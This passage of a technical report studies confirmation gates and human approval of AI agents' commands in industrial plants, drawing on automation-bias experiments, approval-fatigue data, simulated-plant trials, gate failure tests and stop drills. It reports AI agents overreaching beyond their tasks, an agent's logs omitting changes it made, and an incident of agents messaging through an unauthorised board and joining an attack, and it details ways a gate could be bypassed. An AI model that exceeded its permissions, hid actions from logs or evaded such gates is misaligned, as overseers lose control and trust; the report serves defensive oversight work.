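The experiments closest to a confirmation gate used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature in range by itself until a valve sticks or a sensor fails. An alarm then goes off, and the person in charge has to find the cause and order a repair. An automated aid offers a diagnosis. The person can check it against tank levels, flow rates and trend graphs, but has to click on each reading, which then stays visible for ten seconds.

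In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave this task to 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and the other three had aids that automated different amounts of the work. The most automated aid carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis, much as a confirmation gate releases a command. The students had trained for hours, and the experimenters had warned them to check every diagnosis.

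After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Five of the 14 students with the confirm-to-run aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, as did 13 of the 28 with the other two aids. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The aids still reduced mistakes overall. Students who had one diagnosed almost all the other faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. Over all 19 faults, that is roughly 0.4 mistakes per student with an aid and 1.7 without. But plants install confirmation gates to catch cases like the one remaining fault, on which the aid made people much less accurate. Medicine has a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer advice reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice increased them by 86.6%.

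Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to disprove it, but they spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. So even if a gate's log shows that an operator opened the pressure trend before approving 8.4 bar, it doesn't prove that they took it in.

Students with the confirm-to-run aid first skipped the checks that took more effort. Some faults could be confirmed only by changing something in the system and watching the result, and these students tended to leave out that step. On the steam header, the equivalent is walking over to the permit board. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work.

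Two other experiments from the same Berlin research group used versions of this simulation. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 students confirm or veto the aid's diagnoses, and made the aid fail early in the session for half of them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested wrong diagnoses and missed alarms.

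| Experiment and group | Students | Correct diagnoses in the main run before the wrong one | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, confirm-to-run aid | 14 | 18 | 35.7% |
| Manzey and colleagues, other two aids | 28 | 18 | 46.4% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, no earlier failure seen | 44 | 5 or 20 | 20.4% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, one earlier failure seen | 44 | 5 or 20 | 4.5% |
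| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 11 | 74% |

The groups are small, and their rates, which range from 4.5% to 74%, vary too much to reliably predict the rate in any other setting. Training may explain part of the variation, since Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute test of their skills. Still, the rates are poor by the standards of process safety. Bridges sets a limit of one in ten for responding too late to an alarm, and only the students who had already seen the aid fail stayed below that rate, although accepting a wrong diagnosis is a different kind of failure.

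### Whether experienced operators do better

A control-room operator knows the plant far better than a student knows a simulation, and has more to lose from a mistake. Some evidence suggests this helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work. Three of the nine studies that found bias also matched experts with real tasks, and their bias was much weaker than in the other six. Many participants in those six were paid online workers with little reason to check anything. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public.

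Expertise doesn't remove the problem, though. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with pilots whose aircraft were icing up. When an aid recommended the wrong response, the pilots did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that something didn't fit. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. The finding about teams matters for two-person approval because, if both people trust the agent for the same reason, the second approval adds less protection than an independent check would.

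The best test would use real operators in a realistic control room, but few researchers have access to one. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator to test a common theory that more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at handling failures. They did not find this trade-off, though other researchers dispute the conclusion because of the study's methods. The dispute concerns automation in general, so it does not settle how often a crew would approve an AI agent's wrong command.

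Operators will probably catch more bad commands than students do, but nobody appears to have published how often they catch those proposed by AI agents. Until a plant has measured this for its own operators, it would be unwise to count their approval as more than a partial safeguard.

### When bad proposals are rare

In most of these experiments, the wrong advice came within a few hours. A good agent might go weeks between bad proposals, which could make them harder to catch, because people who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. The best-known evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

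The result only partly applies to a control room. Both tasks involve a long run of harmless items and a yes-or-no answer. But the tool is visible in the picture to anyone who looks long enough, whereas the panel for 8.4 bar may show nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the operator has to remember a heat exchanger or go and find a permit. Operators also get minutes for each decision and make perhaps ten a day, while the searchers went through hundreds of pictures at a few seconds each. It seems reasonable to expect an effect in the same direction in a plant, but the 30% is not an estimate of what operators will miss.

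Research on automation has similar findings. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely when a system is highly reliable. In one experiment it cites, people caught more of an aid's failures when the aid failed more often, though still fewer than people working by hand. Reichenbach and colleagues, however, found that students accepted a wrong diagnosis no more often after 20 correct ones than after 5. The 20 correct diagnoses took only two hours, so the experiment is weak evidence about operators who see no errors for a month.

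A more reliable agent is still safer overall. In 1,000 of Wolfe's pictures, 500 tools with a 7% miss rate leave 35 undetected, while 10 tools with a 30% miss rate leave 3. But operators account for a smaller share of that safety, so a plant should be careful about attributing an agent's good record to the people who approve its commands.

### How people approve AI agents' actions

Software developers now approve large numbers of agents' actions, and in August 2026 one supplier published figures on how carefully they do it. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, had earlier written in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The company calls this approval fatigue.

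Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment and approved the agent's commands. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts.

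There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on somebody else's code and faced no consequences for a mistake, whereas an operator who approves a wrong chlorine dose is responsible for the water. Even so, the experiment is large, and it measures whether people refuse one bad command in a long series of harmless ones, which a gate depends on.

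Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't by itself show that users miss bad commands, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval doesn't show trust in the agent either, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

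When prompts become a nuisance, people switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of problems with agents. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of these the user had let the agent's actions go through automatically. Operators usually can't switch off a gate, but they can press the engineers to widen an operating band, or keep asking for supervised sessions.

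In two other experiments on agents, bad actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without a software background decided whether to approve each of an assistant's 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, and people approved those 40.3% of the time. They may have welcomed some of them, since most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a third let it read private messages. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were bad, and people with the plainest prompt approved 55.0% of them. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad command per session and approved it 86.4% of the time. Approval was therefore highest where bad commands were rarest, as expected from the search experiments, but the tasks and screens differed so much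 that rarity may not be the reason.

### How many proposals one operator can review

Fatigue depends partly on how many proposals an operator reviews and how long each takes, which a plant can calculate. If an agent sends 12 proposals an hour and the operator needs 3 minutes for each, including a look at the trend, reviewing takes 36 minutes of every hour, or 60% of the operator's time. That leaves 24 minutes for alarms, telephone calls, handovers and the rest of the plant.

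It might seem that the operator can keep up with 40% of the time to spare. But proposals don't arrive at even intervals, and one that arrives while the operator is busy has to wait. The simplest model of this is a single-server queue known as M/M/1, which assumes random arrivals, review times that vary randomly around their average, and one person who deals with requests in order. If λ is the number of arrivals an hour and μ is the number the operator could review in an hour of continuous work, then

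average time to a decision = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

share of decisions that take longer than *t* = e^(−(μ − λ)*t*)

Here λ is 12 per hour and μ is 60 ÷ 3 = 20 per hour. The average decision takes 1/8 of an hour, or 7.5 minutes, including 4.5 minutes of waiting. About 26% of decisions, or e^(−8/6), take more than 10 minutes.

| Proposals an hour | Operator's time used | Average time to a decision | Over 6 minutes | Over 10 minutes |
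|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 3.5 min | 18% | 6% |
| 6 | 30% | 4.3 min | 25% | 10% |
| 12 | 60% | 7.5 min | 45% | 26% |
| 16 | 80% | 15 min | 67% | 51% |

The six-minute column matches the time available to decide about the blocked tank. At 12 proposals an hour, nearly half the decisions would come too late to meet that limit. The gate can help by listing urgent proposals first, but the operator still has to stop whatever they are reading.

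The model is rough. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, the average at 12 proposals an hour would be 5.25 minutes instead of 7.5. But the model also assumes the operator can always set aside all other work to review proposals, which no operator can do. Real proposals also tend to come in bunches, because an upset that triggers one often triggers several.

An operator can clear the queue by spending less time reading each proposal. If each review takes one minute, 12 proposals an hour take up only 20% of the operator's time, and the average decision comes 75 seconds after the proposal arrives. Nothing on a dashboard would reveal a problem, because commands would be going through and the operator would be keeping up. A sudden drop in approval times is therefore a reason to check how carefully operators are reviewing.

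Alarm standards offer a useful comparison for how many of an agent's proposals an operator can handle. Under ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard for alarm management, an average of about 6 alarms an hour per operator is very likely acceptable, and about 12 is the most that is manageable. EEMUA 191 sets a similar target of no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running. These limits were written for alarms, but a proposal also interrupts the operator and requires a decision, and it may take longer to deal with than a familiar alarm. An agent that sends 12 proposals an hour would use up the whole manageable load even with no alarms. It would be more sensible to count alarms and proposals together against the limit of 6 an hour, which would leave room for two proposals an hour on a shift that averages four alarms an hour.

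False alerts also add to operators' workload. CISA lists AI-generated alarm errors among the risks of using AI in operational technology, because they distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

### The case for oversight before and after the action

Some critics conclude from results like these that approving individual actions is the wrong way to supervise an agent. In the TechRadar opinion article *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at the network company Extreme Networks argues that approval can become "a ritual without meaning" as alerts multiply and the system proves reliable. The executive proposes that people judge outcomes instead and let an agent earn more freedom.

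*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's many small actions can together do serious harm, even if each matters little. A person who reviews every action loses the benefit of having an agent, but one who reviews only overall patterns may not see the harm until it has happened. The paper's example is an assistant that handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour, where neither kind of review gives the researcher much control.

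Baum and colleagues propose moving most of the human work to before and after the action. Beforehand, a person writes a "normative agenda" for the agent to work within, which contains rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda. This division comes from Sheridan, who listed the supervisor's jobs as planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. People find monitoring the hardest to keep up, so Baum and colleagues put more weight on the others.

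Much of this is already good practice. A plant can fix an operating band for the chlorine dose beforehand and review a supervised session later the same day. A limit on total change also catches a slow drift that an operator could not see from any single request. For an agent that trims a dose within a safe band, these measures are better supervision than asking an operator to confirm every adjustment.

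Inspecting an agent's work afterward works less well when the harm is quick and permanent. An inspection the next morning won't help if a wrong dose reached the first house in 20 minutes. Inspection also depends on the quality of the records. In one of the TechRadar article's own examples, an agent repairs a network fault overnight and a person checks the logs in the morning, but the logs leave out three broader changes the agent made during the repair.

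Setting good limits beforehand is also hard. In the experiment with the 18-action day, another group of 35 people wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the moment of action. They also blocked less overreach than the people who had no rules and answered every prompt. Plant engineers with a hazard analysis should write much better rules than these volunteers did in a few minutes. But "ask" is tempting for engineers too, because it lets them avoid deciding beforehand whether a command is acceptable.

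The two approaches overlap. Baum and colleagues keep human intervention for cases that meet the agenda's escalation conditions, and a state-change command in a plant is an obvious case to include. The confirmation gate can then be reserved for a few consequential commands. Reviewing four of these in a 12-hour shift, at 3 minutes each, would take less than 2% of the operator's time.

Reviewing fewer proposals may also help operators catch the bad ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals in a month, of which 50 could do real damage, and five of those 50 are bad. If the other 950 contain no bad proposals, reviewing only the 50 raises the share of bad proposals the operator sees from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10. If rarity makes people careless, removing the harmless proposals should make them more alert to the rest. This is an inference from the search experiments, and nobody seems to have tested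 it with agents' commands.

Automatic checks can remove many bad commands before an operator has to judge them. A May 2026 survey, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, described risk-adaptive screening as the only mechanism claimed to offer both high security and low fatigue, and found no product that used it. By August, Anthropic had made a check of roughly this kind the default in Claude Code. An AI classifier blocks commands it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest run. In the company's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers had seen. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which traces where an agent's data came from, detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of forbidden effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

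Dangerous commands that a classifier misses seem to be harder for people to catch too. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%, compared with their overall catch rate of 13.6%. Six is a small sample, but it would be a mistake to multiply the failure rates of the person and the machine as if they were independent.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they probably had little outside knowledge to draw on. A plant operator may know about the paper permit for the heat exchanger, which no automatic check can read. This is the best reason to keep human confirmation. It also suggests that fixed checks should handle ranges, interlocks and totals, so that the operator can spend those 3 minutes on what the records leave out. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production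 infrastructure.

### Which remedies have evidence

The strongest evidence in process control is for letting people experience the aid's errors. In a study of students by Reichenbach and colleagues, a single wrong diagnosis at the start of the session cut the share who accepted a later wrong diagnosis from 20.4% to 4.5%. Students who had seen the early error also checked more of the necessary readings, 97.4% compared with 92.0%. This supports planting known errors among an agent's proposals, with safeguards to keep them from reaching the equipment. However, the session lasted two hours at most, so the result doesn't show how long the effect would last in ordinary work.

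The planted errors have to include the kinds that operators need to catch. Bahner and colleagues let half their students see the aid miss two faults during training. When the aid later missed a fault for the first time, 18% of these students overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others. But they were just as likely as the others to accept a wrong diagnosis. People apparently learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail. An operator who has practised only on proposals with impossible values may still approve a plausible value for the wrong loop.

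Warnings help much less than seeded errors. All three groups of students had been told that the aid could fail, and many accepted its wrong diagnosis anyway. The 2010 review concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That is compatible with the results for seeded errors, because a remedy can make a mistake rarer without preventing it. But a warning about automation bias in the annual safety course won't be enough.

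Forced comparison makes the person form a view before the machine's answer can influence it. In an online experiment about choosing healthier ingredients, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide first or wait for the advice than when they received it immediately with an explanation. A gate could require the operator to enter the header pressure they would choose before it shows the agent's 8.4 bar. Requiring them only to open the trend is probably not enough, since many of the students in Berlin opened every reading and still made mistakes. The extra step takes time, so it suits only the few commands that matter most.

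Some evidence suggests that people make better decisions when they see fewer prompts. Anthropic's testers did worse as the number of prompts increased, and Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans are rarer than commands, but they also give people more to disagree with. The people who wrote standing rules are a counterexample, since they saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 yet approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for those who saw every prompt. This comparison is imperfect because the two groups were asked about slightly different sets of actions. Saving operators time is reason enough to cut the number of prompts, but doing so may not improve each decision.

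Better explanations have helped operators less than one might expect. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an aid that recommended which way to steer to avoid a collision. People followed its wrong advice 60.6% of the time when they could see how it worked and 51.3% when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Operators need evidence that could contradict the agent, which an account of the agent's reasoning seldom contains.

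Other ideas are still only proposals. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, which makes obvious sense for a plant, but no trial has tested it. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account of oversight before and after the action and leave others to measure how well it works. Some products already let users approve a whole plan instead of each step, but the difference between 39% and 3% doesn't show whether the users rejected the right plans.

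## Testing the gate and deciding when to loosen it

A confirmation gate fails if its software releases a command without approval, or if an operator approves a command they should have refused. Engineers should test for both before relying on the gate in a real plant. They also need to know how often the agent proposes harmful commands. Published trials have mostly measured this, and only on simulated plants.

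### Trials on simulated plants

The most detailed trial is *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), from Imperial College London. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and separates the two in a distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of duty and standby pumps, and 11 protective interlocks that the agent can't override. Each of the 20 test scenarios includes one to three of ten faults, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that reads low. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

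The agent could change setpoints within fixed ranges, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. A plan could contain at most three commands, and the agent had up to four attempts at each decision. Software first rejected any plan with a command outside the permitted list or range. The remaining plans went to one of five validation set-ups. The table shows the number of scenarios in which the plant still stopped.

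| Model and schedule | No further check | Same model as judge | 30-minute simulation | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding once per event | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, once per event | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, once per event | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, once per event | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

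The trial had no human approver, so it tested only the automatic checks that would come before one. The agents clearly helped, although in the four scenarios with a single failed pump the remedy was to start the standby, which conventional automation can also do. The fixed rules, which cover evidence, authority and procedure, made the largest difference with the weakest model. Vyas and Mercangöz helped develop those rules. They ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance.

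Some permitted commands made matters worse. When the drum was leaking, an agent whose commands had no further check lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened.

Vyas and Mercangöz also paused the simulated plant while the agent and the checks were working, so their results don't include the effects of delay. If the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant stops about 6.9 minutes later. Mistral with the simulation check averaged 405 seconds (almost 6.8 minutes) per decision, which would leave an operator in a real plant no time to approve the command. GPT-5 nano with the fixed rules averaged 28 seconds when it decided once per event, which would leave about six minutes to detect the fault, approve the command and start the pump.

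An earlier trial, *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on two simulated systems, a batch mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor. Software checked each plan against interlocks, operating limits and a simulation, and a safety fallback took over if the agent found no acceptable plan in time. The agents reached valid decisions within the time each process allowed. Both trials used small models and share authors and methods, so neither is a good guide to the error rate of the model a plant might choose.

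A plant that runs its own trial should score the agent's actions separately from its diagnoses. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose this for industrial language models in *ADMITBench*, because a correct diagnosis can still lead to an action that breaks a procedure or relies on a bad sensor. In OperAItor, for example, GPT-5 nano ranked a real fault first in 15 of the 20 scenarios and among its top three in all of them, yet the plant still stopped in 5 to 11 scenarios when that model made the diagnoses. Misra and colleagues also count "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is poor. They have not yet published any model results, and they warn that passing the benchmark does not authorize deployment.

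### From the test bench to the live plant

CISA recommends testing first on infrastructure built for that purpose, where simple simulations can be repeated quickly. Owners can then move to realistic equipment outside production, including hardware-in-the-loop setups, which connect real controllers to a computer that simulates the process. The AI system should go into production for further tests only after sufficient testing on that equipment.

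For the steam header, engineers could connect a spare PLC to a computer that calculates the pressure. A scaling mismatch between the gateway and the PLC would then appear with the first approved command. A software simulation that used the gateway's own table might miss it.

In Shahid and colleagues' draft, an agent starts in shadow mode, in which it reads live data but its proposals go only into a log. It then moves to a trial mode in which people review every result, and then enters production. CISA's stages don't include a shadow mode.

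| Stage | Where the agent's commands go | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Test infrastructure | Simulated controllers | The gate passes its software tests, and engineers have reviewed the agent's response to recorded faults |
| Hardware in the loop | Spare controllers and a simulated process | The gate passes every failure test on the real protocol and network equipment |
| Shadow running | A log | Engineers have explained each disagreement with the operators, and the number of proposals is manageable |
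| Gated live use | The plant, after approval | The conditions for loosening, set separately for each kind of command |

Shadow running should use the real gate with its output disconnected, so that engineers can also measure how many proposals an hour would reach the operators. The operators shouldn't see the proposals yet, because they might follow them by hand, and their decisions would no longer be an independent comparison. A disagreement between the agent and the operators doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, so an engineer has to examine it.

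A shadow run can't show what would have happened if the agent's proposal had been carried out. If the agent proposes a header pressure of 8.4 bar and the operator keeps it at 8.0, every later reading is taken with the header at 8.0. A month of shadow running may also contain no serious faults, so the agent should be tested on recorded and simulated faults first.

When live use begins, every command should need approval, including those that engineers expect to let through without approval later if they stay within an operating band. A sensible start is one control loop on the day shift, when an engineer is present. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) suggests a readiness check before each move to a more realistic environment. By then, people should have reviewed the plant information that the agent uses, and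 every executed action should have an auditable record and a documented fallback.

### Tests that the gate must pass

The failure tests should run on the hardware-in-the-loop rig, where a mistake can't affect the real process. In the examples below, the header pressure is 8.0 bar and the agent's pending command would raise it to 8.4 bar.

| Test | What the engineer does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
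| Altered value | Approves 8.4 bar, then changes the queued write to 9.4 | The PLC keeps 8.0, and the gate logs the mismatch |
| Expired approval | Delays an approved write until its authority has expired, then repeats the test with the gate's clock set back | The PLC keeps 8.0 both times |
| Lost network | Cuts the connection before the approval arrives; in a second run, cuts it after the write but before the reply | First run: the PLC keeps 8.0. Second run: the gate logs the result as unresolved, alerts the operator and doesn't retry |
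| Absent operator | Leaves a request unanswered; in a second run, freezes the display during a veto window | The gate cancels both commands and logs why |
| Ungated path | Tries to write to the PLC from the agent's computer and account, directly and through the SCADA server, the operator's display and the engineering workstation | Every attempt fails and triggers an alert |
| SIS trip during a hold | Raises the simulated pressure to 10 bar while a command is waiting, then repeats the test with the gate switched off | The valve closes within its normal time in both runs, and the gate cancels the held command for good |

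Engineers should read the result of each test from the PLC and its output rather than from the gate's log, because a faulty gate may also log the result incorrectly. They should repeat each test many times with slightly different timing, because a write that arrives a few milliseconds before its approval expires may expose an error that occurs only once in several hundred runs.

A gate that refused everything would pass most of these tests, so they also have to include valid commands. An approved command for 8.4 bar should reach the PLC exactly once, within the plant's declared delay. The operator's own controls should work throughout.

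*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a paper on software agents, lists further cases for testing approval checks, including an approval that somebody has already used, an approval for a different scope, an outdated policy, and a test program that claims human authority. A plant should certainly test the last case by having a program with the agent's credentials submit an approval in an operator's name.

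Any automatic rules that screen proposals before the operator sees them also need tests with bad proposals. In OperAItor, the fixed rules blocked a test agent's deliberately inadmissible proposals in 12 of 20 cases. Four of the blocked proposals would have bypassed a protective function, six lacked required evidence, and two omitted steps in a procedure. A plant with that result should find out what happened in the other eight cases before going further.

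### Seeded-error trials of operators

Engineers can measure how often operators approve bad commands by planting some among the agent's proposals. The gate marks each planted command internally and can't release it, even if an operator approves it. The first trials should run in a training simulator, and later ones can run in the control room during normal work.

The planted errors should resemble mistakes an agent might make, such as a normal value for the wrong loop, a proposal based on a drifting sensor, or a proposal of 8.4 bar when a paper permit limits the header to 8.2. Operators should know that the plant runs such trials, but not when. The gate should reveal each planted error right after the decision, so that the operator doesn't adjust something else because of it. It shouldn't plant any errors during an upset.

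A perfect score proves less than it seems to. If an operator's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all of *n* independent bad proposals is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 60 bad proposals, *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. A quick approximation for a perfect score is 3 ÷ *n*.

| Bad proposals shown | Approved by mistake | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
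|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 22% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

Suppose an agent makes five dangerous proposals a month, or 60 a year. Even if operators catch all 60 planted errors in a test, their true miss rate could be high enough to release about three dangerous commands a year. That may be tolerable if the result is a wasted batch of product, but not if it is a wrong chlorine dose. For commands with such serious consequences, the plant needs a safeguard in addition to the operator.

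The bound also assumes that every planted error is about equally hard to catch and that the operators are equally careful. If five operators each see 12 of the 60 errors and catch them all, the upper bound on the miss rate is 4.9% for the group but 22% for each operator.

At one planted error per 12-hour shift, a control room needs 30 days to collect 60 results and about five months to collect 299. Planting more errors would be faster, but operators may check more carefully if they see more bad proposals than usual, which would make the measured miss rate too low. A sensible compromise is to get most of the results from the simulator and occasionally plant errors in the control room to check that the miss rate on normal shifts isn't much higher.

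The trial should also count the good proposals that operators refuse. An operator who refuses everything has a miss rate of zero but keeps the agent from doing any useful work.

### Drills for stopping the agent

The stop button needs its own test. Homeland Security Newswire calls for a stand-down drill, which checks that an agent told to stop has stopped acting and lost access to systems. The article argues that organisations should give agents no access until they are sure of this.

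In a plant, the supervisor could press stop at an unannounced moment during a supervised session. An engineer who didn't set up the agent would then make the following checks.

1. Try the agent's credentials on the gateway, the SCADA server and the data archive. Every login should fail.
2. Look for open connections, background scripts and scheduled tasks. None should remain.
3. Compare the PLC's record of writes with the time of the stop. No write should arrive after the limit the plant has declared, such as one second.
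4. Check again the next day for delayed commands.

The agent's own statement that it has stopped doesn't count as evidence. The drill should also cover a lost outside connection.

Where several agents work together, the drill has to stop all of them. At a waterworks, for example, an engineer who stops the dosing agent should check whether it had already passed its task to the agent that schedules the pumps. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages through an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Homeland Security Newswire, which takes these figures from an investigation by the nonprofit METR, concludes that tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

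The drill can also test the operators, who should run the process without the agent for at least an hour after the stop. If they struggle to keep up, the plant depends too heavily on the agent, and money may be better spent on more training or staff than on more software.

### What to log and measure

For each proposal, the gate should record the exact command, the readings and explanation shown on the screen, the model's version, who decided, and when the panel opened and closed. It should also record whether the command took effect and whether anyone later reversed it. The following measures can be calculated from these records.

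| Measure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Approval and refusal rates | The agent's proposals have improved or worsened, or operators are reading them differently |
| Decision time | A sudden drop may mean that operators have stopped reading |
| Expiries | Operators are overloaded, or the agent is sending proposals that nobody needs |
| Edits before approval | The agent has the right idea but the wrong value |
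| Reversals within a day | Operators released commands that they later regretted, or conditions changed |
| Blocked writes and unresolved results | The agent is exceeding its permissions, or the network is faulty |
| Misses in seeded-error trials | Operators have become less careful, or the planted errors are harder |

Averages can hide a problem, so engineers should compare shifts, operators and kinds of command. Shahid and colleagues recommend distinguishing edits that keep the agent's decision from those that replace it. For example, an operator who changes 8.4 bar to 8.3 has refined the proposal, while one who keeps 8.0 and opens a hand valve at the dryer has rejected the agent's reasoning. Shahid and colleagues also caution that such corrections can be wrong, because reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

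A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that the agent is safe. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad. A careful operator refuses those 20 and approves 98%, while an operator who never reads the panel approves 100%. A careful operator would also approve 100% if none of the proposals were bad, so a 100% rate can mean either that the agent made no bad proposals or that the operator didn't check them.

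Planted errors help engineers estimate how many bad proposals operators approve. If operators miss 10% of planted errors and correctly refuse 18 of the agent's real proposals, the best estimate of the number of bad proposals is 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20, which means operators approved about two. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble the real ones, but it gives engineers a reason to check the approved commands for bad ones.

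### When to use a lighter gate

Loosening the gate might mean requiring one approval instead of two, replacing an approval with a veto window, or widening the operating band. The decision to loosen it should begin with the hazard analysis. If one bad command could cause serious harm that nobody could correct in time, no record of good behaviour justifies removing the approval. Engineers would first have to change the plant, for example by adding an interlock or storing treated water for longer.

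For less dangerous commands, Shahid and colleagues outline a test for promoting an agent. The agent must complete a minimum number of tasks with no critical incidents or policy violations, and with low rates of overrides and rejections. It should also decline to decide about as often as expected, and people must sign off on the change. But rejection rates may be low because operators approve commands without looking, so a plant should also use evidence that doesn't depend on their approvals.

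1. A component outside the agent enforces the new limits, and engineers have judged every command within them acceptable.
2. An engineer has reviewed at least 300 proposals of this kind, made by the current model, and found no bad ones. By the formula for seeded errors, this puts the rate of bad proposals below about 1%.
3. Those proposals cover the conditions in which the agent will work, including nights, start-ups and heavy rain.
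4. The gate has passed its tests, and the latest stop drill succeeded.
5. The process engineer and the operations manager have approved the change for a fixed period, such as six months. After that, the stricter gate returns unless they renew it.

Even if PIC-101 meets the second condition for setpoints up to 8.5 bar, raising the top of its band from 8.3 to 8.5 would be a mistake if the plant keeps its permits on paper. Even 8.3 bar is too high when the temporary exchanger is connected, and 300 good proposals made without the exchanger don't show what is safe with it. The plant should first link the permit system to the gate, so that a new permit lowers the limit automatically.

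The gate should be much easier to tighten than to loosen. Any operator on shift should be able to restore the approval requirement immediately, without giving a reason first. The requirement should also return automatically if a bad command reaches the equipment, if the agent finds a path around the gate, or if operators reverse two of the agent's wrong commands in a quarter. A change to the process should also trigger it, since CISA warns that such changes can make a model less accurate.

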